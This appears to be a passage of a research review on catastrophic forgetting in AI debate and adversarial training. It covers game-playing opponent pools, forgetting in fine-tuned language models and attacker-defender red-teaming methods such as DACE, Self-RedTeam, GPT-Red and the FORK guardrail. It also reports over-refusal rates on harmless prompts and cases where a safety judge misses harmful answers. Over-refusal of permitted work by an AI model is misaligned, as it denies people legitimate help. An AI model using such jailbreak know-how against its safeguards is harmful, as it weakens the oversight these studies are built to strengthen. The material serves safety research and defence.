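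In April 2019, OpenAI opened the finished agent to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 times to 29 teams. This is some indirect evidence that it was robust against a broad range of opponents. However, OpenAI had also randomised the characters, their equipment and the starting conditions during training, so the result can't show how much the pool contributed.

### AlphaStar's sampling rule and comparison

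Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of past opponents directly. They built AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game about building and commanding armies. In their prioritised sampling rule, each past version gets a weight based on x, the current agent's win rate against it:

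weight = (1 − x)^p

The chance of meeting a version is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p gives more of the games to the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three past versions in 99%, 80% and 40% of games. Their weights are 0.0001, 0.04 and 0.36, so they get about 0.02%, 10% and 90% of the games, whereas uniform sampling would give each a third.

Vinyals and colleagues wanted the agent to do well against every opponent, not just on average. An agent that plays against a uniform mixture of opponents can ignore one rare but strong strategy and still win most of its games. Prioritised sampling makes that strategy come up more often until the agent learns to beat it, but an opponent that the agent always beats never comes up.

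The main agents in the full system played 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against past players chosen by the prioritised rule. The same rule chose opponents for the other 15%, but only from past main players that the agent could no longer beat and specialised opponents called main exploiters. If no such opponents existed, these games went to self-play. Separate workers kept testing the agents against past players, so the system could detect when an agent started losing to a player it had once beaten.

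Vinyals and colleagues compared the sampling rules in smaller experiments on one map, with both sides playing the same StarCraft race. Each rating came from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. They also took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this over training as a rough measure of forgetting.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
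|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, sampled uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

When the agent trained only against its current version, it lost more often than it won, on average, against its most difficult past version. Mixing in past opponents raised its lowest win rate against any past version by 25 percentage points. The two agents differed by only 21 Elo points, which under the standard formula means the higher-rated one would win about 53% of games between them. Comparing only their ratings would have missed most of the difference in forgetting.

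Having a pool of opponents affected forgetting much more than how opponents were sampled from it. Uniform and prioritised sampling gave almost the same lowest win rate, but prioritised sampling gave a higher rating. Agents trained with either method were much weaker than agents trained by self-play for the same amount of time, presumably because they learned little from many of their games. Training against both past and current opponents avoided this problem.

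The lowest win rate is an imperfect measure of forgetting, because an agent that kept its old skills could still lose to an old version through a rock-paper-scissors pattern. The experiments also appear to have kept a penalty for drifting from a model of human play and rewards for following strategies sampled from human games. These would have helped preserve old strategies even without a pool, so forgetting might be worse in self-play from scratch.

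The agents also needed opponents that past versions did not supply. In the same small setting, Vinyals and colleagues added main exploiters, which trained only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. They then added league exploiters, which looked for weaknesses shared by all the players. A measure of how well the group resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% with the main exploiters and to 62% with both kinds, and the main agents' Elo rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824. DeepMind (2019) also reported that playing against a mixture of all previous strategies had not been enough to produce strong StarCraft II agents. An opponent pool in debate would have a similar limit, because past proposers can tell only the lies they learned in training.

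The full AlphaStar run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of players would be hardest to exploit at each point in training, and recent players received most of the weight. The team took this as a sign that the system was not cycling or getting worse. This is direct evidence about that run, but the team did no run of the same size without past opponents, so only the smaller experiments show the effect of training against past opponents.

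### Evolving programs with a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) counted cycles in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other, and the last one running wins. A warrior might scatter fatal instructions through the memory, copy itself to many places, or search for its opponents before attacking.

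In each round of their method, the language model GPT-4.1 mini proposes changes to existing warriors. An evolutionary search tests the changed warriors and keeps the best one of each behavioural type. The types are based on how much memory a warrior covers and how many processes it starts. The overall winner becomes that round's champion, and the next round has to produce a warrior that does well against earlier champions. Kumar and colleagues varied how many of these champions each new warrior had to face. They ran the method starting from 96 different human-written warriors.

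They defined a cycle as three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When each new warrior faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest, the total number of cycles across all the runs fell by 77%. This is a controlled comparison, but its measure is close to what the search was optimising, because a cycle requires at least one earlier champion to beat a later one, and the longer history selected for warriors that could withstand earlier champions. The result does show that one program can often counter many old opponents at once.

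The runs that used only the latest champion as an opponent still started every round of the search with all the previous champions as candidates. In Rosin and Belew's terms, these runs saved old players for their genes but not for testing. Cycles were common anyway, so keeping old answers available was not enough when the tests didn't favor them.

Cycles could also occur alongside real progress. Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors, and the share that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds at every history length. By contrast, warriors evolved against a single fixed opponent stayed narrow. A separate experiment evolved one warrior for each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, these warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of the opponents, but each one managed only 27.9% on average.

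The language model's weights did not change in any of these runs, so catastrophic forgetting in a neural network can't explain the cycles. The cycles came from the selection of programs and from the game itself. The fall in cycling supports using a long opponent history against cycles of this kind, but it is little evidence of how quickly a critic's weights would lose a refutation.

### How far the results apply to debate

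In StarCraft or Core War, the rules determine who won, but a debate judge can make mistakes. Suppose an early critic defeated the cancelling trick by complaining that the solution was too short, and the judge accepted this complaint. If an opponent pool later brought the trick back, the critic would keep being rewarded for the same complaint, which might also work against short honest solutions. The critic could therefore keep beating the trick without being able to explain what is false about it.

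Arguments are also easier to disguise than most game strategies. A saved StarCraft agent plays the same way, and a Core War program runs the same instructions every time. But a proposer could describe cancelling x − 3 as "removing the common factor", or use the same trick on another equation. A critic that beats the stored version may have learned to react to its wording. In debate, high win rates against old opponents would therefore be weaker evidence of lasting skill than in games, unless the tests included new versions of the old lies.

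Games may exaggerate the problem in another way, because a player often has to give up one strategy to use another. Prey can't stay still and run at the same time, but a critic can know many refutations and use only the one it needs.

The discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, has a task closer to a critic's. It learns to tell real images from the generator's fakes, while the generator learns to fool it. In the standard method, the only fakes the discriminator trains on are current ones, so once the generator stops drawing hands with six fingers, the discriminator gets no more practice at rejecting them. Detecting this flaw doesn't prevent it from detecting others, so if it later accepted such hands, forgetting would be a more natural explanation than a trade-off between strategies. However, it keeps seeing real hands, which could preserve the skill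 without any old fakes.

The AlphaStar comparison probably offers the most useful lesson for measuring debate training. An agent's weakness against its past versions barely showed in its average strength, but it did show in its worst result against one of them. A similar test for a critic would pair it with many earlier proposers and report both its average and its worst result. Someone would still need to check that worst result by hand, since the judge might have made a mistake or the earlier proposer might have given a correct answer.

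It is harder to predict from these experiments how much debaters would forget. Nolfi and Floreano's predators had 32 adjustable parameters and AlphaStar had 139 million, while the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained had 8 billion. Those debaters also started with broad knowledge of language, which may make a refutation easier to retain or relearn.

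## Measurements of forgetting in language models after further training

A beaten lie can return only if the critic gets worse at refuting it after the lie disappears from training. Researchers have often measured this kind of forgetting in language models, usually by training a model on something new and then checking what it can still do. Their tests cover mathematics, general knowledge, safety behaviour and negotiation. None of the studies below tested whether a model could still refute a particular false argument, so their relevance to debate depends on how closely refutation resembles the skills they did test.

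### How other training damages a skill

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for how one small update for a new task affects performance on an old one:

change in the old task's reward ≈ step size × ⟨g_old, g_new⟩

Here g_new is the direction in which the update moves the weights, and g_old is the direction that would improve the old task fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, their inner product is positive and the update improves performance on the old task; if the inner product is negative, the update worsens it. While the old task is still in training, worse performance lowers the reward, and later updates repair the loss. After the task is removed, nothing corrects the drift, which the decay rate δ represents in the model above.

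If a model already performs a skill about as well as it can, g_old is close to zero. The damage then depends mainly on how far the weights have moved, and at first it grows with roughly the square of that distance. A short run might therefore show almost no forgetting even if a run several times as long would show a clear amount.

The standard test of forgetting trains a model in two stages. *When Domains Interact* (2026), for example, trains a model on one domain, such as mathematics, then on a second, and compares its mathematics scores before and after the second stage. Many studies skip the first stage and check whether an existing model's general benchmark scores fall after further training. The two-stage test is closer to debate, because a critic would learn its refutation through reinforcement learning before losing it. A model learns its general abilities from vast amounts of earlier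 text, so they may be harder to erase.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone supplies, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. Two 2025 papers found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They tried dozens of training settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, but with supervised fine-tuning, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp fall in those scores.

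*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on larger Llama and Qwen models. The table gives the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points. Negative values are slight gains.

| New task | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, reinforcement | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
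| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On the arithmetic puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the Llama model's accuracy by 60 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 26. Less learning therefore does not by itself explain why the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less.

Both papers attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. Imitation can train a model to give answers it would almost never have given, whereas reinforcement learning only makes answers it already gives more or less likely. Forgetting mostly stayed low when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the original model and, separately, when they switched to a simpler algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model trained on fresh answers it had generated at the start of each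 pass through the data.

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers to the new task have moved from the original model's. They measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classifying network and 71% in their language models. In the small network, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52.

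Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that the source of the answers is decisive. They repeated the Llama experiment on general knowledge with different settings for supervised fine-tuning, and one setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate (smaller steps per update) and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by about 1 point but preserved 9 points on the old tasks. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, on answers from the original model, but did not reach the same performance on the new task. So the disagreement is partly about how thoroughly each team searched for good settings.

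The limited forgetting under reinforcement learning is encouraging for debate, but part of the explanation may not apply to self-play. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning settles on the successful policy closest to the starting model. The proof assumes a fixed reward, but in self-play the critic's reward changes whenever the proposer changes its arguments, so many small changes to the model could add up to a large one. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the target was far from the starting point.

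### Cases where reinforcement learning causes forgetting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, where they trained a model that reads both images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, average accuracy was 70.1% when they tested the model on each task straight after training on it, but 55.9% at the end. No training followed the last task, so the drop came entirely from the first four, which lost about 17.7 points on average. This loss was 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with supervised fine-tuning.

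They also tested whether the old skills depended on particular weights. Their method discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it cut the drop in performance on the first four tasks to about 3 points. When they protected an equal number of randomly chosen weights instead, the drop was about 16 points. This supports the idea that forgetting comes from changes to the weights that an old skill depends on.

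The usual penalty for drifting from an earlier model did not reliably help, because training applies it only to current prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on drift on the old prompts instead:

loss on the old task ≤ B√(HD/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percentage points requires D to stay below 0.00004, though the actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. In debate, the old prompts would be debates containing the vanished lie. A penalty that covers only current debates would not directly constrain the critic's replies to that lie.

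Related tasks seem to interfere less with each other. *Beyond Forgetting* used five task sequences, each drawn from a single category such as algebra or spatial puzzles. Later training lowered performance on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points on average. In a sequence of ten algorithmic tasks, 82% of task pairs had training updates that broadly agreed in direction. If refuting different lies involves similarly related skills, practice on current lies would help preserve the ability to refute old ones.

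Of the skills tested in these studies, negotiation is the closest to arguing. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a 2026 study of small language models, found that reinforcement learning on a calendar task lowered scores on bargaining by 0.151 and on job interviews by 0.168, while training on some other tasks improved scores on one another. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that when models were trained with reinforcement learning on chat and mathematics in sequence, the second stage hurt performance on the first, whichever order was used.

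*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning in successive stages, warns that such conflicts can cause forgetting when similar prompts carry sharply different rewards, as when one stage favours concise answers and another favours detailed ones. A critic's prompts are much alike from one debate to the next. If long, detailed objections earn more reward against its current opponent, the critic could stop giving the one-line check that used to beat the cancelling trick.

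### Length of the training runs

Most of these runs were short. Shenfeld and colleagues made one pass through their data for reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues made two, which comes to roughly 190 to 310 updates if their batch sizes count prompts. *Beyond Forgetting* divided 500 updates among all the tasks in a sequence, so each task in a sequence of ten got 50. Debate training could run much longer, especially if developers kept training the debaters during deployment, as Buhl and colleagues propose.

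At the decay rate in the worked case above, 200 updates would lower an unpractised skill only from 99% to about 81%. The general skills that Chen and colleagues tested fell by much less, so they probably decay more slowly. However, the runs were too short to show whether the losses would level off or accelerate. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that performance on other domains kept falling as training continued.

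Individual answers can also change while the average stays steady. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared eight checkpoints from each training run. Models answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the end. Some of this could be chance. If each checkpoint answered once, a model with a constant 50% chance of answering a question correctly would appear to have forgotten it about half the time. Still, a critic could likewise lose particular refutations while its average score stays steady.

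### Erased or merely unused skills

A model can stop performing well on a task and still keep much of the knowledge the task requires. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 updates on a new one. When the researchers then retrained the model on half of the old data, its accuracy recovered on the other half, so the model must have kept much of the old knowledge.

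Psychologists have used faster relearning as a sign of hidden memory since the nineteenth century. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applied the idea to speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. A model that had lost German relearned it faster than other models learned it for the first time. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's earliest layers, which suggests that those layers had kept traces of the language.

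Safety performance can also recover quickly. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) trained models on safety, then on another capability, and then on a random 5% of the original safety data. The last step nearly restored their original safety performance and only slightly reduced the other capability.

Fast relearning may not last, however. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that generated sequences from a set of layered rules. Fine-tuning removed some of the rules, and the researchers later reintroduced them, starting from different checkpoints. The networks relearned most of the removed rules much faster than untrained networks learned them, but lost this advantage after long fine-tuning. Relearning began to slow while the rules were still almost perfectly detectable in the networks' internal activity, so part of the delay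 came from undoing the learned tendency not to use them.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) gives a similar account of how models forget facts. It separates a loss of access, which affects all old facts together, from a slower erosion of each fact. A critic might likewise first stop raising an old objection and only much later lose the knowledge behind it. Bringing the lie back early would then let the critic recover quickly, but after a longer wait the critic could have to relearn the refutation almost from scratch.

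Recovery is probably harder in debate than in the relearning experiments, where researchers usually show the model correct examples. A critic has to find the refutation itself. If it gives the right reply only 1% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of eight attempts will contain it. A lie that returns during training could therefore win for some time even if the critic still knows enough to refute it.

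The critic's ability to relearn forgotten skills quickly gives no protection after training ends, because its weights no longer change. A different prompt can sometimes restore access to a skill, so telling the critic to check for division by zero might help. But someone would have to know in advance which error to mention.

### How much replay preserves

Replay, which mixes old data into the new training data, can prevent some of this loss. In experiments on factual knowledge, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when old data made up just 10% of the mix. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that low learning rates can also reduce forgetting but require many more updates, whereas replay allows a high learning rate without much forgetting.

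The size of a replay share depends on what researchers count. *Forget About It* (2025) trained a model on law and mixed in old mathematics examples at 1%, 5% or 10% of input tokens. The law answers were short, so mathematics supplied about 11%, 38% or 56% of the tokens the model learned to produce. At the lowest share, only about 400 of roughly 740 updates contained any old mathematics. A debate developer would face the same issue, because a stored debate could contain a long exchange but only one short refutation for the critic to learn from.

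*CapTrack* (2026) tested the effect of replay by removing general replay data from training on legal tasks while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Replay reduced forgetting in some cases and increased it in others, depending on the model, the ability and the training method. One possible reason is that general data doesn't always exercise the ability at risk. Similarly, replaying ordinary debates might do little to help a critic retain a refutation it needs only against one kind of lie.

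Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of replay under reinforcement learning. On the ten algorithmic tasks, final accuracy was 49.9% without replay. Mixing in old prompts and having the current model answer them again raised it to 63.3%, but reusing an earlier model's answers lowered it to 47.5%. This suggests that debate training would do better to store the lie and have the current critic write a new reply than to train on the critic's old reply.

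Across all five task sequences, replaying prompts raised final accuracy by 6.4 points, entirely because the models learned current and future tasks better. Forgetting was slightly worse, so better retention does not explain the improvement. The method also favoured prompts the model got right only some of the time, so it wasn't designed to maintain skills the model had already mastered.

### General knowledge and habits specific to a lie

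The best reason to expect a refutation to last is that it draws on knowledge the model keeps using elsewhere, as the cancelling trick does. Reinforcement learning did little damage to general knowledge in the short runs by Chen and colleagues, and training on one reasoning task often helped with related ones.

But the critic also needs the habit of choosing the right objection and stating it in a form the judge accepts. The experiments on lost access suggest that this habit could fade well before the underlying knowledge does.

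Average benchmark scores might not show this, much as average ratings didn't in the AlphaStar experiments. If a critic knew 1,000 refutations and completely forgot two, its average success rate would fall by only 0.2 points, no more than the smallest losses in the table above. But a proposer that found either of the lies those two refuted could win with it every time.

Researchers could test for forgetting directly by taking a critic that reliably beats the cancelling trick, training it further on debates without the trick, and retesting it at regular intervals with new wordings and equations. They could also show the critic the false solution outside a debate and ask whether it is valid. If the critic identifies the division by zero there but does not raise it in the debate, it can still recognize the error and has lost only the habit of raising it.

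## Experiments with language models trained as attacker and defender

Some results from safety training for language models come close to such a test. In several recent methods, one model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to draw a harmful answer from a second model, the defender. A safety judge, usually a third model, decides whether the answer is harmful, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever side won. The defender also earns reward for answering harmless prompts, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything. An attack corresponds to a lie in debate, and a safe answer to a refutation. Attacks that stop working can drop out of training, as beaten lies can.

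Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, gave a name to what might happen next. They call it "defense adversarial forgetting" and define a forgetting statistic to detect it:

F(t₀, t) = average over x in H(t₀) of [ASRₜ(x) − ASRₜ₀(x)]

H(t₀) is the set of attacks that the attacker wrote at step t₀ and that succeeded against the defender at that step. ASRₜ(x), the attack success rate, is the chance that attack x gets an unsafe answer from the defender at step t. F measures how much the success rate of a set of attacks rises between two steps. For example, if the attacks succeeded 60% of the time at step 100 and 75% of the time at step 300, F is 15 percentage points. The defender has forgotten something if F exceeds a chosen tolerance.

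### Old attacks with and without replay

DACE stores successful attacks in a replay pool and mixes them into the defender's later training. To test the pool's effect, Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 defender once with the pool and once without it. For each run, they took 4,000 attacks stored around each of three training steps and retried them on that run's final defender. Training ended at about step 300.

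| Step at which the run stored the attacks | Success against the final defender, with replay | Success against the final defender, without replay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% |
| 200 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| 300 | 8.1% | 12.8% |

Without replay, the oldest attacks worked more than three times as often as with replay, and the gap was much smaller for the newest attacks. Forgetting would produce this pattern. Differences in attack strength would more likely have produced the opposite, because later attacks had to get past a better-trained defender.

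However, computing F requires the success rate at both steps, and the table has only the later one. The defender without replay may have learned to resist the step-100 attacks and then lost the ability, or it may never have learned to resist them properly. F could even be negative in that run. Each of these attacks had succeeded at least once when the run stored it, so their average success rate at that time may well have been above 24.5%. Testing the same attacks at several steps in between would have shown whether the defender learned to resist them and then forgot. The comparison also uses only one training run per condition.

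The defender without replay failed more often against the old attacks even though it also refused more harmless prompts. It answered 90.0% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and 95.6% on another, while the defender with replay answered 94.0% and 99.4%. These results count against the simpler explanation that the defender without replay had become more willing to answer everything, harmful or not.

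The run without replay also suggests that practice against some attacks doesn't fully protect the defender against others, even others in the same categories. DACE sorts attacks into 120 categories and gives the attacker a bonus for attacks in neglected ones, halved if the attack fails. The run kept this bonus, and by the end the stored attacks covered 99% of the categories. The defender had therefore faced a wide variety of attacks, yet about a quarter of the attempts with step-100 attacks succeeded.

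Replay helped the defender less against attacks from outside the run. On a separate benchmark, removing replay from the full system raised attack success from 6.8% to 16.0%. But adding replay to MAGIC, an earlier attacker-defender method without the categories or the bonus, lowered attack success only from 19.8% to 17.8%. MAGIC's result had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between training runs, so the 2-point drop could easily be chance. Stored attacks seem to help much more when they are varied.

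### How the pool chooses what to replay

The pool keeps two numbers for each attack: a count of successes, s, and a count of failures, f. A new attack enters with s at 1 and f at 0. When the pool replays it, the defender writes four answers. If any of them is unsafe, s rises by 1, and if all four are safe, f rises by 1. The estimated threat is:

threat = (1 + s)/(2 + s + f)

This gives 2/3 for a new attack, 1/2 after one replay with only safe answers, and 2/5 after two. At the start of each round, the system multiplies both counts by 0.9, because results against an older defender are weaker evidence about the current one. If the system doesn't replay an attack for a long time, its estimate moves back towards 1/2 and becomes less certain.

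The system chooses which attacks to replay by Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing known rewards against uncertain ones. For each stored attack, it draws a random value from the range of threat levels that the attack's counts make plausible, then replays the 32 attacks with the highest values. Attacks that often succeed usually get high values, but an attack with few recent results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets one too. The 32 replayed attacks join 64 new ones in each defender batch, making up a third of the prompts. The pool holds at most 4,000 attacks, and if the system chose evenly from a full pool, it would replay each attack about once every 125 steps.

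The system prunes an attack when its estimated threat falls below 0.45 and it has more than two recorded results, including the success that got it into the pool. The system can therefore prune an attack after two replays that produce only safe answers.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) introduced an earlier form of replay for this kind of training, which Yu and colleagues call SSP. SSP replays past exchanges in which the model earned a low reward, so that the model can learn from its old failures. According to Yu and colleagues, it ranks stored exchanges by the judge's score plus a bonus that depends on how often it has replayed them. They object that one lucky refusal can lower a dangerous attack's rank, and that the ranking can treat an attack tried once the same as one tried ten times. These objections are reasonable, but Yu and colleagues did not compare DACE with SSP, so their results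 don't show how much DACE's changes improve retention.

### Attacks that the defender has already beaten

The lies that matter for the debate loop are those a critic once refuted reliably. F leaves out the equivalent attacks, which the defender once blocked reliably, because H(t₀) contains only attacks that were succeeding at t₀.

Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200, and 60% at step 300. The defender has become worse against this attack since step 200, but F(100, 300) counts it as a 20-point improvement. F(200, 300) almost certainly leaves the attack out, because the attacker has probably stopped writing it by step 200, and the few remaining attempts rarely succeed. Computing F for every pair of steps could therefore still miss the attack's return.

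Pruning has a similar effect on training. An attack that still works in 8% of attempts, about the average for the full system in the table, has a 51% chance of getting eight safe answers in a row. The pool would therefore discard about half of such attacks within their first two replays. The loss to current training is small, since a defender that nearly always succeeds learns little from each replay. But once an attack has left the pool, training no longer tests the defender against it, so the defender could lose its resistance undetected. SSP's preference for low rewards also directs replay towards current and recent failures.

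Yu and colleagues reply that pruning removes one stored attack, not a whole category. The attacker still gets its bonus for neglected categories, so it should write similar attacks again. Debate training normally has no equivalent bonus, so a proposer that has stopped using the cancelling trick would have no incentive to return to it or to anything like it.

### How attacks disappear from training

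Yu and colleagues also tested attackers from different points in training against four models that were not involved in the training. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time at step 150 but only 14.3% at step 300, below the 33.5% for an untrained attacker. As MAGIC's defender improved, its attacker moved away from attacks that would still have worked on other models. DACE's attacker, which had a bonus for variety, rose from 63.5% to 67.7% over the same steps.

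This result comes from one run of each method, and MAGIC's attacker may have become too specialised to its own defender. Either way, it supports the early part of the debate loop, in which the proposer loses strong arguments that have been beaten, and it shows that the attacking side can lose skill. A proposer that can no longer tell a lie convincingly is less dangerous during training, but this doesn't help if someone else tells the lie later.

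In some methods, the search procedure itself makes beaten attacks rare. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new attacks before each update of the defender and records which branches of the search have succeeded. The search visits a branch less often once the defender has learned to reject its attacks, though an exploration bonus that grows for neglected branches occasionally sends it back. Unlike DACE, the system never gives old counts less weight. If a branch failed 50 times early on and then succeeded ten times in a row because the defender had forgotten, its recorded success rate would still be only 17%.

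Attacks can also narrow when the defender never changes. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and its attacks gradually converged on a few themes. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. This could slow forgetting because the defender practices against more kinds of attack, but the attacks at any given moment may still leave out old ones.

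### Success against the current attacker

Training reports often plot the rate at which the current attacker beats the current defender. This rate can fall steadily even if the defender no longer resists old attacks, because the current attacker has mostly stopped using them. The invented figures below give the attack success rate for every pairing of three attacker checkpoints with three defender checkpoints.

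| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40% | 10% | 45% |
| Attacker 2 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Attacker 3 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

A plot of the current pairs would show 40%, 30% and 20%, which looks like steady progress. Only the top row shows that defender 2 learned to stop attacker 1 and that defender 3 could no longer do so.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used self-play on a much larger scale at OpenAI, with computing power comparable to the company's largest reinforcement learning runs after pretraining. Their attacker, GPT-Red, trained against a varied population of defenders that were all learning at the same time. It therefore faced many opponents at once, but only current ones, whereas the opponent pools used for games include past versions. Wallace and colleagues plotted the attacker's success against one of these defenders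 during training, and described the learning as healthy because the attacker kept adapting as the defender improved. This is evidence that neither side had stopped learning, but it doesn't show whether the defender could still stop the attacker's earlier versions.

They also tested across generations of models, and report that GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. These results belong in the lower left of the table above, where a late attacker meets early defenders. They show that the attacker is strong, and perhaps that it has kept the skills it needs against older models. Forgetting by a defender would appear in the upper right, where an early attacker meets a late defender.

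Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam mainly on 14 safety benchmarks, where it cut attack success by up to 95% for models that already had safety training. It also did better than training on a fixed set of attacks. A fixed benchmark is a fairer test of the defender than its current opponent, because the questions don't change as the attacker learns. If someone ran it at several checkpoints, a rise in attack success would be a sign of forgetting. But a benchmark is unlikely to contain the particular attacks that this defender beat and then stopped seeing. Self-RedTeam has no replay, as Yu and colleagues note, so it would be a useful system in which to look for such attacks.

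Training on the game's reward alone could make the model worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues mixed in supervised examples that the model had generated itself. This follows the same principle as replaying old attacks.

### Tests against earlier attackers

Yu and colleagues tested the full DACE system with cross-play, which pairs attackers from every round with defenders from every round. No attacker from an earlier round succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a later defender. Attackers succeeded between 1.56% and 3.44% of the time against defenders from their own round. The earlier attackers wrote new prompts for this test, so a defender couldn't pass just by recognising stored ones. This is good evidence that defenders trained with replay kept their resistance. The test covered only the full system, so it can't show how much they would have forgotten without replay.

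The choice of judge may also matter at rates this low. On one benchmark with no attacker, the judge used in training rated 0.9% of the DACE defender's answers as harmful, while an independent judge, GPT-4o, rated 12.2% as harmful. The two judges had agreed closely about the model before safety training. If the cross-play test used the training judge, the default for the paper's safety tests, it could have missed some successful attacks by old attackers.

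In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail, a language model that checks the actions an AI agent proposes and blocks harmful ones. Starting from an untrained guardrail, they updated the attacker and the guardrail four times each, then ran cross-play, in which every saved attacker played against every saved guardrail. Averaged over all attackers, attack success was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. They report that the guardrail made most of its gains in these early rounds.

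The falling average gives no sign of widespread forgetting over those two updates, but it could hide forgetting of a single attacker. In the invented table, the average for each defender falls from 52% to 30% to 27%, even though attacker 1 returns to its original success rate. The average also includes attackers that did not yet exist when the guardrail was trained, and only the older attackers test whether the guardrail has kept a skill.

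The test was also small, with only 65 pairs of tasks, so one changed outcome moves the result for a single attacker and guardrail by about 1.5 points. Each pair had a harmful and a harmless goal in the same simulated setting. The system had trained on these same pairs, and the results helped determine which checkpoint to deploy, so they describe training and don't estimate performance on new tasks.

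A more basic difference between FORK and debate training is that FORK's model weights never change, as in the Core War experiments. Both sides improve by revising a written library of instructions, and a guardrail can lose a useful rule only when a revision removes or weakens it. The stable results therefore provide little evidence about catastrophic forgetting, and are more relevant to a debate system that keeps its refutations in a written memory.

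Man and colleagues kept all the checkpoints because they expected that training only against the latest attacker could reopen old weaknesses. Before each update, they used the results of matches between saved players to calculate the mixture of attackers that would do the most damage against the best possible mixture of guardrails, then drew up to three opponents from it. They also gave every checkpoint a small extra chance of selection, so an attacker that the guardrail already beat could still return. In DACE, attacks pruned from the pool have no such chance.

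When Man and colleagues trained only against the latest opponent, attack success on new tasks rose from 31.1% to 36.2%. This is modest evidence in favour of keeping a pool of past opponents, since it comes from one training run of each version and 474 test scenarios. The test also used a new attacker built on a different language model. Training against past opponents may therefore have made the guardrail more robust in general, but the result is only indirect evidence that it reduced forgetting. No saved attacker was the strongest against every guardrail, which is another reason to keep the older ones.

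### Refusals and refutations

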